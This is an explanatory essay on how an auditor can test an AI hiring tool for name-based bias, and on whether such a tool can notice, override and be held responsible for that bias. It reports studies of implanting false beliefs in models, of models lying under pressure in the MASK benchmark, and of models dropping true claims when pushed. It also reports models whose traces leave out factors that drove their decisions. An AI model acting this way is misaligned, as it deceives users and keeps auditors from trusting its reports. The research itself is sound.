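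Even synthetic documents often failed to implant facts that contradict basic knowledge. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also trained stricter probes on examples that included implanted facts, and these probes distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from truths. That doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have detected traces of this.

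Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe any new fact placed in a marked part of its prompt, so that it wouldn't need training on each one. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of false facts, with a marked statement of the relevant fact before each document. They counted a success only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the success rate rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. The original model sometimes went along with a fact too, but it almost always cited the prompt. The trained model cited the prompt less often, but it still gave in to pushback more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

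Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the facts without mentioning the prompt. This raised some of its scores, but they warn that it also made the scores harder to trust, because the training had targeted the measure. Likewise, if developers have trained the hiring tool not to mention names, the absence of names from its reasoning traces is poor evidence that it ignores them.

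*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also found that implanted facts had little effect on what models did. Training on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the models' attitudes when they answered questions directly about those topics, but not what they did in related tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions had weaker effects on questions further from the training topics, but it did influence the models' behaviour in a task that measured gender bias.

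These results may be compatible with those of Slocum and colleagues. The oven setting follows almost directly from the fact about cakes. A fact about factory farming gives a system a reason to act differently only if it also has a relevant goal, such as reducing animal suffering. Training on opinions may change those goals. But the two kinds of training also differed in topic and format, so we can't be sure that a change in goals explains the different results.

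The gender-bias result also suggests that a model can become more or less biased without learning any new claim about women's abilities. If so, a biased decision may come from an attitude rather than a factual belief, and a test for the belief alone would miss the bias.

### Holding out under pressure

An agent that acts on a belief should keep it until it gets a reason to change its mind. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* with five claims that almost everyone accepts: that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that people have landed on the Moon, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They challenged each claim over 20 turns of conversation without giving specific evidence against it. Some challenges appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a model has no real knowledge, only patterns from its training, and so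 can't be sure of anything.

All eight models available in October 2025 gave up claims that they had firmly defended at first. Eight newer models tested in February 2026 were harder to persuade, and some resisted appeals to friendship completely, but they were still vulnerable to philosophical arguments about their own knowledge. They conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, applied that concession to the claim they were defending, and then abandoned the claim. A person who firmly believes that the Earth is round might admit that she can't answer such an argument and still believe it.

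However, the test was very demanding. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure at a given turn if the model gave way in any of the five runs. A model that gave way at some turn in only 1 run in 20 would therefore fail there about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Suspending judgment also counted as giving way. The researchers did not test people on the same conversations.

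Models in one study gave up 2 + 2 = 4, while those trained by Slocum and colleagues defended a false baking temperature through a debate. Neither result shows that models hold false beliefs more firmly than true ones. The debates lasted only four turns and relied on arguments against the specific claim, and the two studies counted failures differently.

Sokol and colleagues also measured only what the models said. A model that agrees that the Earth is flat may just be accommodating the user. Later in the same conversation, we could ask it to calculate the shortest flight path from Sydney to Santiago. If it still used a globe, that would suggest it had agreed out of politeness rather than changed its belief.

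In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what models say under pressure from what they believe. They first gave each model a task that created a reason to mislead, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. They then asked it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer was a yes or no. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, they recorded the model as having no belief. If those answers were consistent but contradicted the model's statement under pressure, they counted that statement as a lie. Among ten models from early 2025 or before, the proportion of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

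These checks would help a judge discount the hiring tool's answers when the firm has instructed it to defend the firm. But repeating a question can't reveal a belief that the tool consistently denies. If post-training had taught the tool to answer, in every neutral setting, that names don't matter, MASK would record that as its belief, even if names affected its recommendations.

### Belief or bypass in the CV test

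The auditor can now test whether the applicant's name affects the tool's recommendation through the tool's estimate of the applicant or in some other way. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

For each of the 2,000 CVs, she uses separate runs to ask for a recommendation and for the probability that the applicant would succeed in the job. She uses the probabilities to estimate z, then adds a term for the name to Smolin and Wilder's formula:

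logit Pr(act) = α + β·logit(z) + γ·name

Here "act" means recommending an interview, and "name" is 1 for an A name and 0 for a B name. If the name changes z, the bias works at least partly through something like a belief about the applicant. If γ is not zero, part of the bias does not work through that belief, because two applicants with the same z but different types of name have different chances of an interview.

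Either route could produce the results of her audit. Suppose that in 340 pairs both CVs are so strong that the tool always recommends them, and in 420 both are so weak that it never does. In the remaining 240 borderline pairs, it recommends 75% of the A-named CVs and 50% of the B-named ones. If its two decisions in each pair are independent, we would expect it to recommend both CVs in 90 of these pairs, only the A-named CV in 90, only the B-named CV in 30, and neither in 30. Adding the strong and weak pairs gives the auditor's totals of 430, 90, 30 and 450.

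The table shows three ways to produce these borderline results, with α = 0 and β = 4. These values put the switching point at z = 0.50, which would suit a firm that considers both kinds of mistake equally bad.

| How the name affects the decision | z with A name | z with B name | γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Bypassing the estimate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
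| By both routes | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

In the first row, a seven-point difference in the estimated chance of success produces a gap of about 25 points in the interview rate. These CVs are close to the switching point, so a slight change in the estimate often changes the decision. The auditor shouldn't dismiss a small difference in z as harmless.

She also needs to measure z well. If the stated probabilities vary a lot between runs, her estimate of z will be imprecise, and γ will include some of the effect that goes through the tool's belief. If the stated probabilities had no connection with the decisions at all, she would conclude that none of the bias went through belief. She can reduce the imprecision by asking the tool for the probability several times and averaging the answers.

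Averaging won't help if the tool has learned to be careful about names and always gives even-handed probabilities. The auditor should also ask questions that are less obviously tests of bias, such as how much supervision each applicant would need or whether to accept a bet on her first performance review. If the answers differ by name and predict the recommendations, the tool's stated probability leaves out part of what it believes.

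Even a well-measured γ shows only that the name affects the tool's output in some way other than through its estimate of success. The tool might expect B-named applicants to do the job well but leave within a year. That would also be a belief, and the auditor could test for it by asking the tool how long each applicant would stay and adding the answer to the formula. If γ stayed well above zero whatever she added, the bias would start to resemble Johnson's truly implicit kind, which involves no belief about the group.

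A difference in z suggests that the tool expects this B-named applicant to do worse, but not that it believes B-named people in general make weaker employees. To test for the general belief, the auditor could add reliable figures to the context showing that A-named and B-named employees perform equally well. If both the difference in z and the gap in interviews disappeared, that would be good evidence that the tool had been acting on a belief about the group. If only the difference in z disappeared, the remaining bias would have to come from something else.

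In the closest published experiment, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for the estimate inside three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B). They found a pattern that represented expertise by comparing a model's internal activity on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with its activity on sentences by beginners. They then gave the models 111 CVs for an IT job, with names that suggested different races and genders. Strengthening the pattern in Gemma-2-2B raised the share of applicants it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and reversing it lowered the share to 24.8%. The pattern therefore influenced decisions, although in Llama-3-8B the rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than the accepted ones.

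Fuentes and Mueller report that the pattern was stronger in some demographic groups than in others, but they found no significant differences in hiring rates. With only 111 CVs, they could easily have missed a gap of six points. Two effects could also cancel out. In the first row of the table, a γ of about −1.1 would give A-named and B-named applicants the same interview rate. Post-training could conceivably do this if it corrected the tool's recommendations without changing its estimates. The auditor's paired test would then find no gap, even though the tool still predicted that B-named applicants would do worse.

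## How to test whether a system can notice and override its own bias

Even if the hiring tool expects B-named applicants to do worse, it might still treat them fairly, as a prejudiced recruiter can if she catches her bias in time. To override a bias fully, a system must accept a standard, detect a conflict with it, hold back the biased response, replace it with one the standard supports, and retain the lesson. A model may do only some of these, so an auditor should test each separately. The tests below don't change the model's parameters, except in a few experiments where researchers temporarily disturbed or switched off part of a network to find out what that part does.

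### An accepted standard

Models readily generate statements that race, gender or a name shouldn't affect a decision. But a person who accepts a standard is also motivated by it. The nearest equivalent in a model is for the standard to affect its output when nobody has mentioned it.

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes a study by Yachao Zhao and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 did badly on this test. The model replaced X and Y with social groups in sentences like "X are nurses as Y are surgeons", and also judged whether such sentences were right or wrong. It tended to write stereotypical sentences even though it tended to label such sentences as wrong when judging them.

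Refusals are better evidence, because a model that refuses has put some standard ahead of its instructions. Lee and Lai sent 12,920 requests to each of three reasoning models. In each request, they asked the model to sort a word into one of two categories and specified whether to follow a familiar association (men with career, women with family) or reverse it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 21% of the requests, and 84% of its refusals came when it was told to follow the association. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 6%, but about 85% of its refusals came when it was told to reverse the association. DeepSeek R1 refused once.

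Nearly all the refusals were in tests about race, where one instruction was to call Black names unpleasant and the other was to call white names unpleasant. A model with an even-handed standard should refuse both about equally often, and neither Claude nor o3-mini did. A refusal therefore shows that a model has a standard, but the auditor still has to find out what that standard is.

### Detection

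An instance of the hiring tool never sees two matching CVs, but it might still notice that a name was affecting its view of one applicant. If it did, we would expect the name to appear in its reasoning trace.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automatic search for cases where this doesn't happen. They call a factor an unverbalised bias if it changes a model's decisions but the model's traces don't give it as a reason. The search has five steps:

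1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might sway a decision, such as gender or a formal tone. It doesn't see any decisions.
2. For each factor, another model writes two versions of an application, one that makes the factor more prominent and one that removes it. A judge model discards factors whose two versions also differ in other ways. This removed 42% of the candidates.
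3. The model under test decides on the original applications. If more than 30% of its traces give the factor as a reason, the program drops the factor.
4. The model decides on both versions of each application. The program applies McNemar's test to the pairs with different decisions, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of factors tested.
5. The program also checks the traces for those split pairs. It drops the factor if the model gave it as a reason in more than 30% of them.

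The program saves computation by starting with a small sample and enlarging it in stages, dropping factors that are unlikely to reach significance. In the auditor's test, the name has already passed the fourth step, with a McNemar statistic of 30. The name would count as an unverbalised bias if it appeared as a reason in the tool's traces for no more than 36 of the 120 split pairs.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.

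| Decision | Applications | Unverbalised biases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | 1,336 | In favour of women (5 models), Black-sounding names (5) and Spanish speakers (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | In favour of women (5), proficient English (3), formal writing (2), ethnic minorities (2) and minority religions (1) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | In favour of racial minorities (4) and women (3) |

The effects were mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points, and they were in the same direction as the small gaps Gao and colleagues found in favour of Black-coded names and women.

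In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Religion did not appear as a reason in either trace. Similarly, the people in Levy's hiring experiments cited whichever qualifications the man happened to have. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and mentioned religion as a factor in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

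To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The search found 85% of the secret biases and correctly set aside all the open ones. The weakest part of the method is probably the program's reading of the traces, which agreed with human annotators in 84% of cases. The smaller effects are also uncertain, since a third of the reported biases had confidence intervals that included zero.

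A model that mentions a factor may still be influenced by it. Grok discussed applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it would remark that a background was irrelevant. The search for unverbalised biases counts such a remark as a mention and excludes the factor, so Grok appeared to have few of these biases, although the researchers think its underlying tendencies were similar to those of the other models. These excluded cases are the most interesting ones for a test of override, so an auditor should keep them and check whether the decision still depends on the factor that the model called irrelevant.

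Training a model to reason doesn't seem to make its traces more complete. In the loan task, QwQ-32B, which developers trained specifically to reason, had as many unverbalised biases as a related model without that training.

### Reports about internal states

A model might notice an influence and leave it out of its trace, so the auditor should also ask about it directly. The answer is useful only if it depends on what happened inside the model, because a model could also produce a plausible answer from what people have written about bias.

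Some evidence indicates that models have limited access to their own states. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Lindsey suggesting that models can sometimes detect that researchers have artificially altered their internal activity. But an inserted disturbance is unusual for the model, whereas a bias from training is part of how it normally works, so a model that can detect the disturbance may not be able to detect the bias.

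To detect its bias, the tool would need to identify what its decision depended on. Mayne and colleagues, as cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, found that models can't reliably produce the smallest change to an input that would reverse their decision, and tend to change too much or too little. People are also typically unaware of what their biases affect.

The auditor could test the tool by asking after each decision, "Would you have decided the same if the applicant had had a name from the other group?" A tool that always answered "yes" would be right about 880 of the 1,000 pairs, so 88% accuracy would be no evidence of self-knowledge. The tool has to answer "no" more often in the 120 pairs where the name changed the decision than in the rest. Even that might only show that it recognises borderline CVs, where any small change could alter the decision. She should also ask about a change that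 has no effect, such as a different house number. If the tool answered "no" about names but not about house numbers, and did so mainly in the 120 pairs, that would be good evidence that it can detect its own bias.

### Reasoning as a way to inhibit bias

Ganguli and colleagues (2023) asked models not to rely on stereotypes, without telling them what was wrong with any particular answer. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the first version of moral self-correction, and says the 2023 work stressed the importance of a model's size and training. Later research found this ability in a model with only 3.8 billion parameters.

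Telling a model to avoid bias can greatly improve its answers. Liu and colleagues tested this with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of questions about pairs of people from different groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't say which person is meant, so the right answer is "unknown". On questions about age, Mistral-7B, a small model, answered correctly 59% of the time. This rose to 87% when the researchers repeatedly told it to avoid bias, and to 99% when they also had it reason step by step.

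Modern reasoning models write out their reasoning without such a prompt. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) used the word test from Bai and colleagues, where a score of 0 means an even split and 1 means completely stereotypical. It tested 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs per stereotype in each condition.

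| Model | Mean score without reasoning | Mean score with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The scores for Claude and the GPT pair fell by more than two-thirds, while the changes for Gemini and Llama were not significant. The Claude result is more informative than the GPT result because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so something else about their training may explain the difference in their scores.

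Apsel and Jones then tested associations unrelated to social groups. The verb "cause" is neutral but often appears near bad things, while "restore" often appears near good ones. The models paired such verbs with pleasant and unpleasant words as expected, and reasoning did not reduce this tendency. Reasoning therefore doesn't weaken all learned associations. It may let a model apply a standard from its post-training, which would include one about stereotypes but probably not one about the verb "cause".

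The pattern across stereotypes fits this explanation. Reasoning had its largest effect on the association between race and guilt, which people widely recognise as harmful. It had almost no effect on associations with skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" also have many uses that don't involve people.

### When reasoning helps less

The results are less encouraging when the test does not name the groups. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues) rewrites BBQ questions so that a detail implies each person's group. For example, a question about who has trouble remembering things might describe Person A as having wrinkles and Person B as having smooth skin. The researchers started with 140 such details and kept the 64 whose meaning student annotators largely agreed on. These details cover age, gender, region, religion, caste and wealth.

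When the question stated the groups, eight models with public parameters answered 88% of the ambiguous questions correctly, and their mean bias score was 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the groups were only implied, the models answered 27% correctly and the bias score rose to 0.32. The models rarely went wrong when the details were irrelevant, such as owning a blue pen, so the extra wording didn't cause the drop.

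Vedula and colleagues then tried three remedies. Asking for a fair answer reduced the bias score to 0.13, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.14, and adding five worked examples to the request for fairness reduced it to 0.05. The first two remedies more than halved the score but left it well above the score for openly stated groups. The effect of reasoning varied widely between models. It cut the score of Qwen3-32B by 90% but slightly raised that of Phi-4-mini. Caste bias was the hardest to remove, and still averaged 0.19 with the worked examples.

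The three commercial models in the study started with much lower bias scores. GPT-5-mini averaged 0.00 because its biases cancelled out. It favoured the stereotype for region (0.36) and leaned against it for religion (−0.19) and gender (−0.18).

Other researchers have argued that reasoning can add bias. *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Muslim and a Mormon who both run from a place where a bomb is about to explode. When a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was asked who planted the bomb, it first wrote that there wasn't enough information. It then brought up associations between religion and terrorism and chose the Muslim.

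The overall figures are weaker evidence than this example suggests. The bias score for ambiguous questions is, among answers that name a person, the share that go against the stereotype, so a higher score means less stereotyping. By this measure, the larger DeepSeek model was less biased than a similar model without reasoning training, scoring 0.51 compared with 0.34. It also gave slightly more correct answers.

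Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, found a clearer disadvantage to reasoning training. They compared three reasoning models with similar models without that training. On ambiguous questions, all three reasoning models showed more bias and gave fewer right answers. For the largest pair, the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical answers was 5.2 percentage points with reasoning training and 1.0 without.

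But when the researchers stopped two reasoning models from reasoning, the models' average accuracy fell by more than ten points and their bias increased. This comparison is more useful than the first because the parameters stay the same. However, the researchers prevented reasoning by inserting a sentence stating that the model had finished thinking, and a model trained to reason may do badly in such an unusual situation.

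The content of the reasoning matters. Human annotators examined 300 traces that had led to wrong answers and found that 85% used a stereotype as the main justification and 74% added details that weren't in the question. Luo and colleagues propose having a model check its first trace for these two faults, which reduced bias on three benchmarks. Wu and colleagues found that a model given DeepSeek's traces answered more questions correctly when the biased steps were removed.

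### Why the results conflict

The results differ partly because the tasks differ. Llama 3.3 70B appears in two of the studies, and in both the researchers asked it to reason step by step. Its score on the word test didn't change, but its bias on BBQ questions with implied groups fell from 0.40 to 0.21. The word test requires the model to assign every word to one group or the other. A BBQ question allows the answer "unknown", so the model can avoid bias if its reasoning shows that the evidence is missing.

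Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 improved greatly on the same word test, but Gemini and Llama did not improve. Apsel and Jones suggest that developers teach models their standards in different ways. If so, a trace can help only if the model has learned the standard.

Finally, researchers measure bias in different ways, and the same answers can look better on one measure and worse on another. Take 100 ambiguous questions, with invented results:

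| | Unknown | Stereotypical | Counter-stereotypical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without reasoning | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| With reasoning | 90 | 8 | 2 |

Luo and colleagues would subtract the number of counter-stereotypical answers from the number of stereotypical ones and divide by all 100 answers, so bias would fall from 0.08 to 0.06. Wu and colleagues would look only at the answers that name a person. Among those, the share that goes against the stereotype drops from 40% (16 of 40) to 20% (2 of 10), so bias would appear to increase. An applicant would care more about the first measure, because it includes all the cases in which reasoning prevented an unfounded judgment.

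None of these tests covers interviews. The closest evidence on hiring comes from Arcuschin and colleagues, who found race and gender effects of about 3 to 5 points in models that reasoned before deciding. Karvonen and Marks had earlier found effects of 6 to 12 points on the same CVs, and that reasoning made them smaller. Reasoning probably reduces bias in hiring decisions, but it doesn't remove it.

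### Does anything stop a biased response?

A lower score doesn't prove that a model inhibited anything. Apsel and Jones describe two possibilities. The trace might introduce egalitarian values early enough that the model never moves towards a biased answer, or the model might start towards a biased answer and then suppress it. Only the second is an override in the full sense, though either would serve an applicant equally well.

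Wu and colleagues observed something like an override in some traces that ended in the right answer. The model took one or two biased steps, then acknowledged the bias, rejected it and returned to the facts in the question. Such passages are the most direct evidence of inhibition, but expressions of doubt alone are a poor sign of it. Luo and colleagues counted words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" that mark a change of direction in a trace. One or two did no harm, but answers were much less accurate and more biased when there were three or more.

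The length of a trace is also ambiguous. In the sorting task described earlier, Lee and Lai measured how much text the models wrote before answering, much as psychologists measure reaction times. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini usually wrote more when the instruction reversed a familiar association, and o3-mini wrote 53% more on average. The same happened when the instruction paired insects with pleasant words, so the effect isn't specific to prejudice. Unfamiliar pairings seem to have been harder for these models to produce.

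Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more when it had to follow a stereotype about race or gender. It often objected to the task in its traces, and it named the Implicit Association Test in about 16% of them. Lee and Lai compare this to the pause in Monteith's model of how people control their prejudice. The comparison is reasonable, but Claude had recognised a well-known test whose instructions openly stated the stereotype, and nothing in an ordinary CV would alert it in the same way.

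A few studies examine a network's internal activity. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026) compared this activity in two image-generating models given stereotypical and counter-stereotypical prompts. The counter-stereotypical prompts produced stronger and more complex activity, which the paper interprets as more deliberative processing. But unusual prompts might have the same effect even if the model detected no conflict.

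Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *I CAN DEBIAS* because they also switched off parts of the network. They compared cases in which a model avoided a stereotypical answer with cases in which it gave one, and looked for units whose responses consistently differed between the two. These units made up less than 2% of the parameters. In Mistral-7B, switching them off reduced the share of right answers to ambiguous questions from 71% to 5%. Switching off a similar set of randomly chosen units reduced it only to 63%.

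Something in the model therefore prevents these answers, and general damage to the network doesn't explain why it stopped working. But the right answer to every ambiguous question was that nobody could tell, so the units may help the model recognise missing information of any kind rather than check its answers for stereotypes. Researchers could test this by switching the units off and asking unanswerable questions that don't involve social groups.

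Models can sometimes recover from a disturbance without being prompted to. McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday topics while they strengthened an unrelated concept in its internal activity. In one run, the model was explaining probability when it began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went back to probability, although the researchers were still strengthening the unrelated concept.

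Such recoveries occurred in 3.8% of 4,877 disturbed runs, and in less than 1% for four smaller models. The model never restarted its answer in 7,892 undisturbed runs. Telling it to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised the recovery rate to 14.8%. Switching off 26 internal features associated with self-correction reduced the restart rate by a quarter, so these features seem to contribute to restarting.

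The researchers also put an off-topic opening into the context of an undisturbed model. That model corrected itself more often than the disturbed one did, which suggests that the restart depends largely on the text already written. This would make it harder for the hiring tool to correct itself, because rejecting a B-named applicant for "thin experience" looks like any other rejection and doesn't stand out the way a paragraph about body positions does in an explanation of probability.

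### Correction without recognition

Liu and colleagues argue that moral self-correction is not an innate ability of language models, because models pick up superficial links between words rather than a general sensitivity to what is morally wrong with an answer. They asked Mistral-7B to identify the stereotyped group in each BBQ question. For four of the six kinds of bias they examined, the model did worse when its context included the self-correction instructions or feedback. In a separate test, it often made its own text less toxic, but was less successful at identifying which of two versions was less toxic.

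These models could therefore replace a biased answer without detecting the bias. That might be enough on a familiar benchmark, but a model that can't identify the bias is less likely to correct it in a new form, such as when a detail of dress implies someone's caste.

The model also received written feedback from a stronger model. The feedback helped on its own, but when the model had already produced reasoning, it tended to follow that reasoning instead of the feedback. If the auditor notices a biased judgment while the hiring tool is running, she may have more success starting a new run than pointing out the bias partway through the old one.

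The experiments don't justify calling the ability to notice and override bias "not innate" in models generally, because they used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. An ability can also be real without being innate, since people have to learn which situations trigger their own biases. The experiments do show that a corrected answer is poor evidence that a model has detected a bias.

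### Replacement

To assess a replacement answer, an auditor needs to know the correct one. Ambiguous questions alone are too easy a test, because a model that always answers "unknown" gets a perfect score. BBQ therefore also includes questions where the text gives the answer, and a model that has only become evasive will do badly on those.

Vedula and colleagues found signs of overcorrection on such questions, with several models mostly giving answers that went against the stereotype when the text named the region that people came from. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.50, meaning that three out of four answers went against the stereotype. This score isn't good evidence of overcorrection, because the correct answers probably ran mostly against the stereotype too. The model's average accuracy across the six categories was 97%. If half of the correct answers on region had fitted the stereotype, at least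 a quarter of its answers there would have been wrong, and the average would have been at most about 96%.

In hiring, the best comparison is with what the tool would decide if the CV had no name. Suppose the auditor asks the tool to review each recommendation for bias, and the review adds 60 interviews for B-named applicants. Both groups now have an interview rate of 52%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

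| | Both recommended | Only A | Only B | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the review | 430 | 90 | 30 | 450 |
| All 60 had a matching A-named CV that got an interview | 490 | 30 | 30 | 450 |
| None of the 60 did | 430 | 90 | 90 | 390 |

In the second row, the tool has mostly corrected the decisions that needed it, and only 60 pairs still get different answers. In the third, it has compensated B-named applicants as a group by offering interviews to people whose A-named counterparts it had also turned down. The gap has disappeared, but the number of pairs with different answers has risen from 120 to 180, and the 90 B-named applicants who lost an interview because of their names still don't have one. An auditor who checked only the overall rates would rate both reviews the same.

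### Retention

Within a conversation, a correction stays in the context and can influence later decisions. Worked examples helped in *ImplicitBBQ*, so a few corrected CVs might help the tool with the next one. Uncorrected decisions stay in the context too, and the tool may follow those instead.

Nothing from one conversation carries over to the next by itself, so Lee and Lai had to repeat the full word lists in every request. The model's bias and its ability to reason about bias both persist. Claude Opus 4.1 repeatedly scored lower on the word test because it produced a new reasoning trace in each run, and it learned nothing from earlier runs. For applicants, a correction made anew each time could be as good as a lasting one, but it depends on the deployer leaving reasoning switched on, and it doesn't improve with practice.

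A saved note or standing instruction might preserve a correction that the model would otherwise lose between runs. To test this, the auditor should have the tool write a note after a correction, then repeat the paired test in new runs with and without the note. If the gap between paired results narrows only with the note, the correction is stored in the product but not in the model itself.

| Condition | What to test | Verdict on the evidence so far |
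| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted standard | Does the standard affect decisions when nobody mentions it? | Partly met, mainly when the input openly names a group |
| Detection | Can the model identify the decisions that a name changed? | Mostly not met: factors often change decisions without appearing as reasons, and evidence of introspection is limited |
| Inhibition | Does bias fall when the model reasons or reviews its answer? | Met in some models and tasks, though it is often unclear whether the model stopped a biased response or never began one |
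| Replacement | Does the new decision match the one for a CV without a name? | Met on many benchmark questions, but not established for hiring |
| Retention | Is the gap smaller in a new run? | Not met by the model alone; saved notes or standing instructions might meet it for the whole product |

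## How to judge whether the system itself is responsible

Failing to notice a bias doesn't always excuse a person. If the human recruiter turned down good applicants because of their names, many people would blame her even though she didn't know she was doing it. The hiring tool also seems likely to fail to detect most of the cases where a name changed its decision. Whether it is fair to hold the tool responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means.

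### Three senses of responsibility

In 2011 the philosopher David Shoemaker distinguished three senses of moral responsibility. An act is attributable to an agent if it expresses her character or values. She is answerable for it if others can ask her to justify it, and accountable for it if they may blame her, sanction her or make her repair the harm.

A recruiter who rejects B-named applicants because she dislikes them is responsible in all three senses, but a person can be responsible in some senses and not others. A mother may keep loving a son who has committed terrible crimes, though she thinks she has no good reason to. Her love reveals a lot about her, but it would be odd to demand that she justify it. A psychopath may be able to explain exactly why he cheated someone, but if he cannot see why other people's interests matter, some philosophers doubt that it is fair to blame him.

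Attributability is the easiest sense of responsibility to apply to the hiring tool. If the gap between A-named and B-named applicants disappeared when the firm stopped asking for people who "fit in", we could infer little from it about the model's character. If the gap persisted under many different instructions, and the tool also suggested closer supervision for B-named recruits, it would look more like a trait. That trait would belong to the parameters or the assistant persona, since no single instance produced the pattern.

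### Control, knowledge and reasons

Philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as requirements for blame. The recruiter isn't to blame for rejecting an applicant if a software fault sent the rejection, or if half the CV was missing and she had no way of knowing.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give an influential account of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On their account, the process that led to the act, which they call the mechanism, has to respond to reasons and be the agent's own. The agent need not have been able to act differently on that occasion.

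Responding to reasons involves both recognising them and acting on them. Suppose the recruiter rejects someone because of an unexplained two-year gap in his CV. If she wouldn't also object to a four-year gap, she would seem to be reacting arbitrarily. Fischer and Ravizza require a person to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, which must include some moral reasons. Their requirement for acting on reasons is weaker. The same mechanism need only sometimes lead her to act differently when she has sufficient reason to. A stricter requirement would excuse weak-willed people, who see the reason and ignore it.

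Ownership depends on the agent's history. If someone had secretly implanted a device that made the recruiter dislike B names, the resulting mechanism wouldn't be hers. To own a mechanism, she must see herself as the source of what it leads her to do and accept that others can fairly praise or blame her for it. She must also base this view of herself on evidence. People normally acquire this view while growing up, as others hold them to account.

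The auditor could test the hiring tool for reasons-responsiveness by taking the 90 pairs in which only the A-named CV got an interview and resubmitting the B-named CVs, each time with one sentence added to the context. The results here are invented.

| Added sentence | Interviews out of 90 |
| --- | --- |
| The applicant prefers to be contacted by email | 10 |
| A former manager confirms that the applicant led a team of twelve | 65 |
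| Rejecting an applicant because of a name is unfair | 35 |

The sentence about email is irrelevant, so those 10 interviews show how often a decision changes for no good reason. The job-related reason produces 55 more interviews than the email sentence, and the moral reason produces 25 more. The auditor should also try the moral sentence on the 450 pairs in which neither CV got an interview. If the tool then recommended many of those applicants too, the sentence would only have made the tool more lenient.

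An evaluator has to keep the mechanism the same when testing a model. A model may respond to a moral reason when it writes a long reasoning trace but not when it is limited to one word. Success with reasoning switched on therefore wouldn't show that its one-word decisions respond to reasons.

Some models might well pass this test. Ownership is harder to establish. Other people shaped the tool's tendencies through training, but people don't choose their upbringing either. The bigger difficulty is the tool's view of itself, because developers can easily train a model to write "I take full responsibility for this decision". To check whether the statement rests on evidence, the auditor could show the tool another program's decisions and tell it they were its own. If it took responsibility for those just as readily, even when it had records showing where they came from, its acceptance of responsibility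 would mean little.

### Are people responsible for implicit bias?

The philosopher Jennifer Saul thinks we shouldn't blame a person for an implicit bias that she is completely unaware of and has only because she lives in a sexist culture. Learning that she probably has such a bias doesn't give her instant control over it. But Saul thinks we can blame her if she then does nothing about it.

In *Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, Holroyd replies that having a bias is different from being influenced by one. Culture may explain why the recruiter associates B names with poor work, and she may not be responsible for that association. But culture alone doesn't explain how strongly it affects what she does. Holroyd cites research by Patricia Devine and colleagues in which people who cared about avoiding prejudice for its own sake showed less bias on indirect tests than people who were also worried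 about disapproval. The difference remained even when a second task made conscious control difficult.

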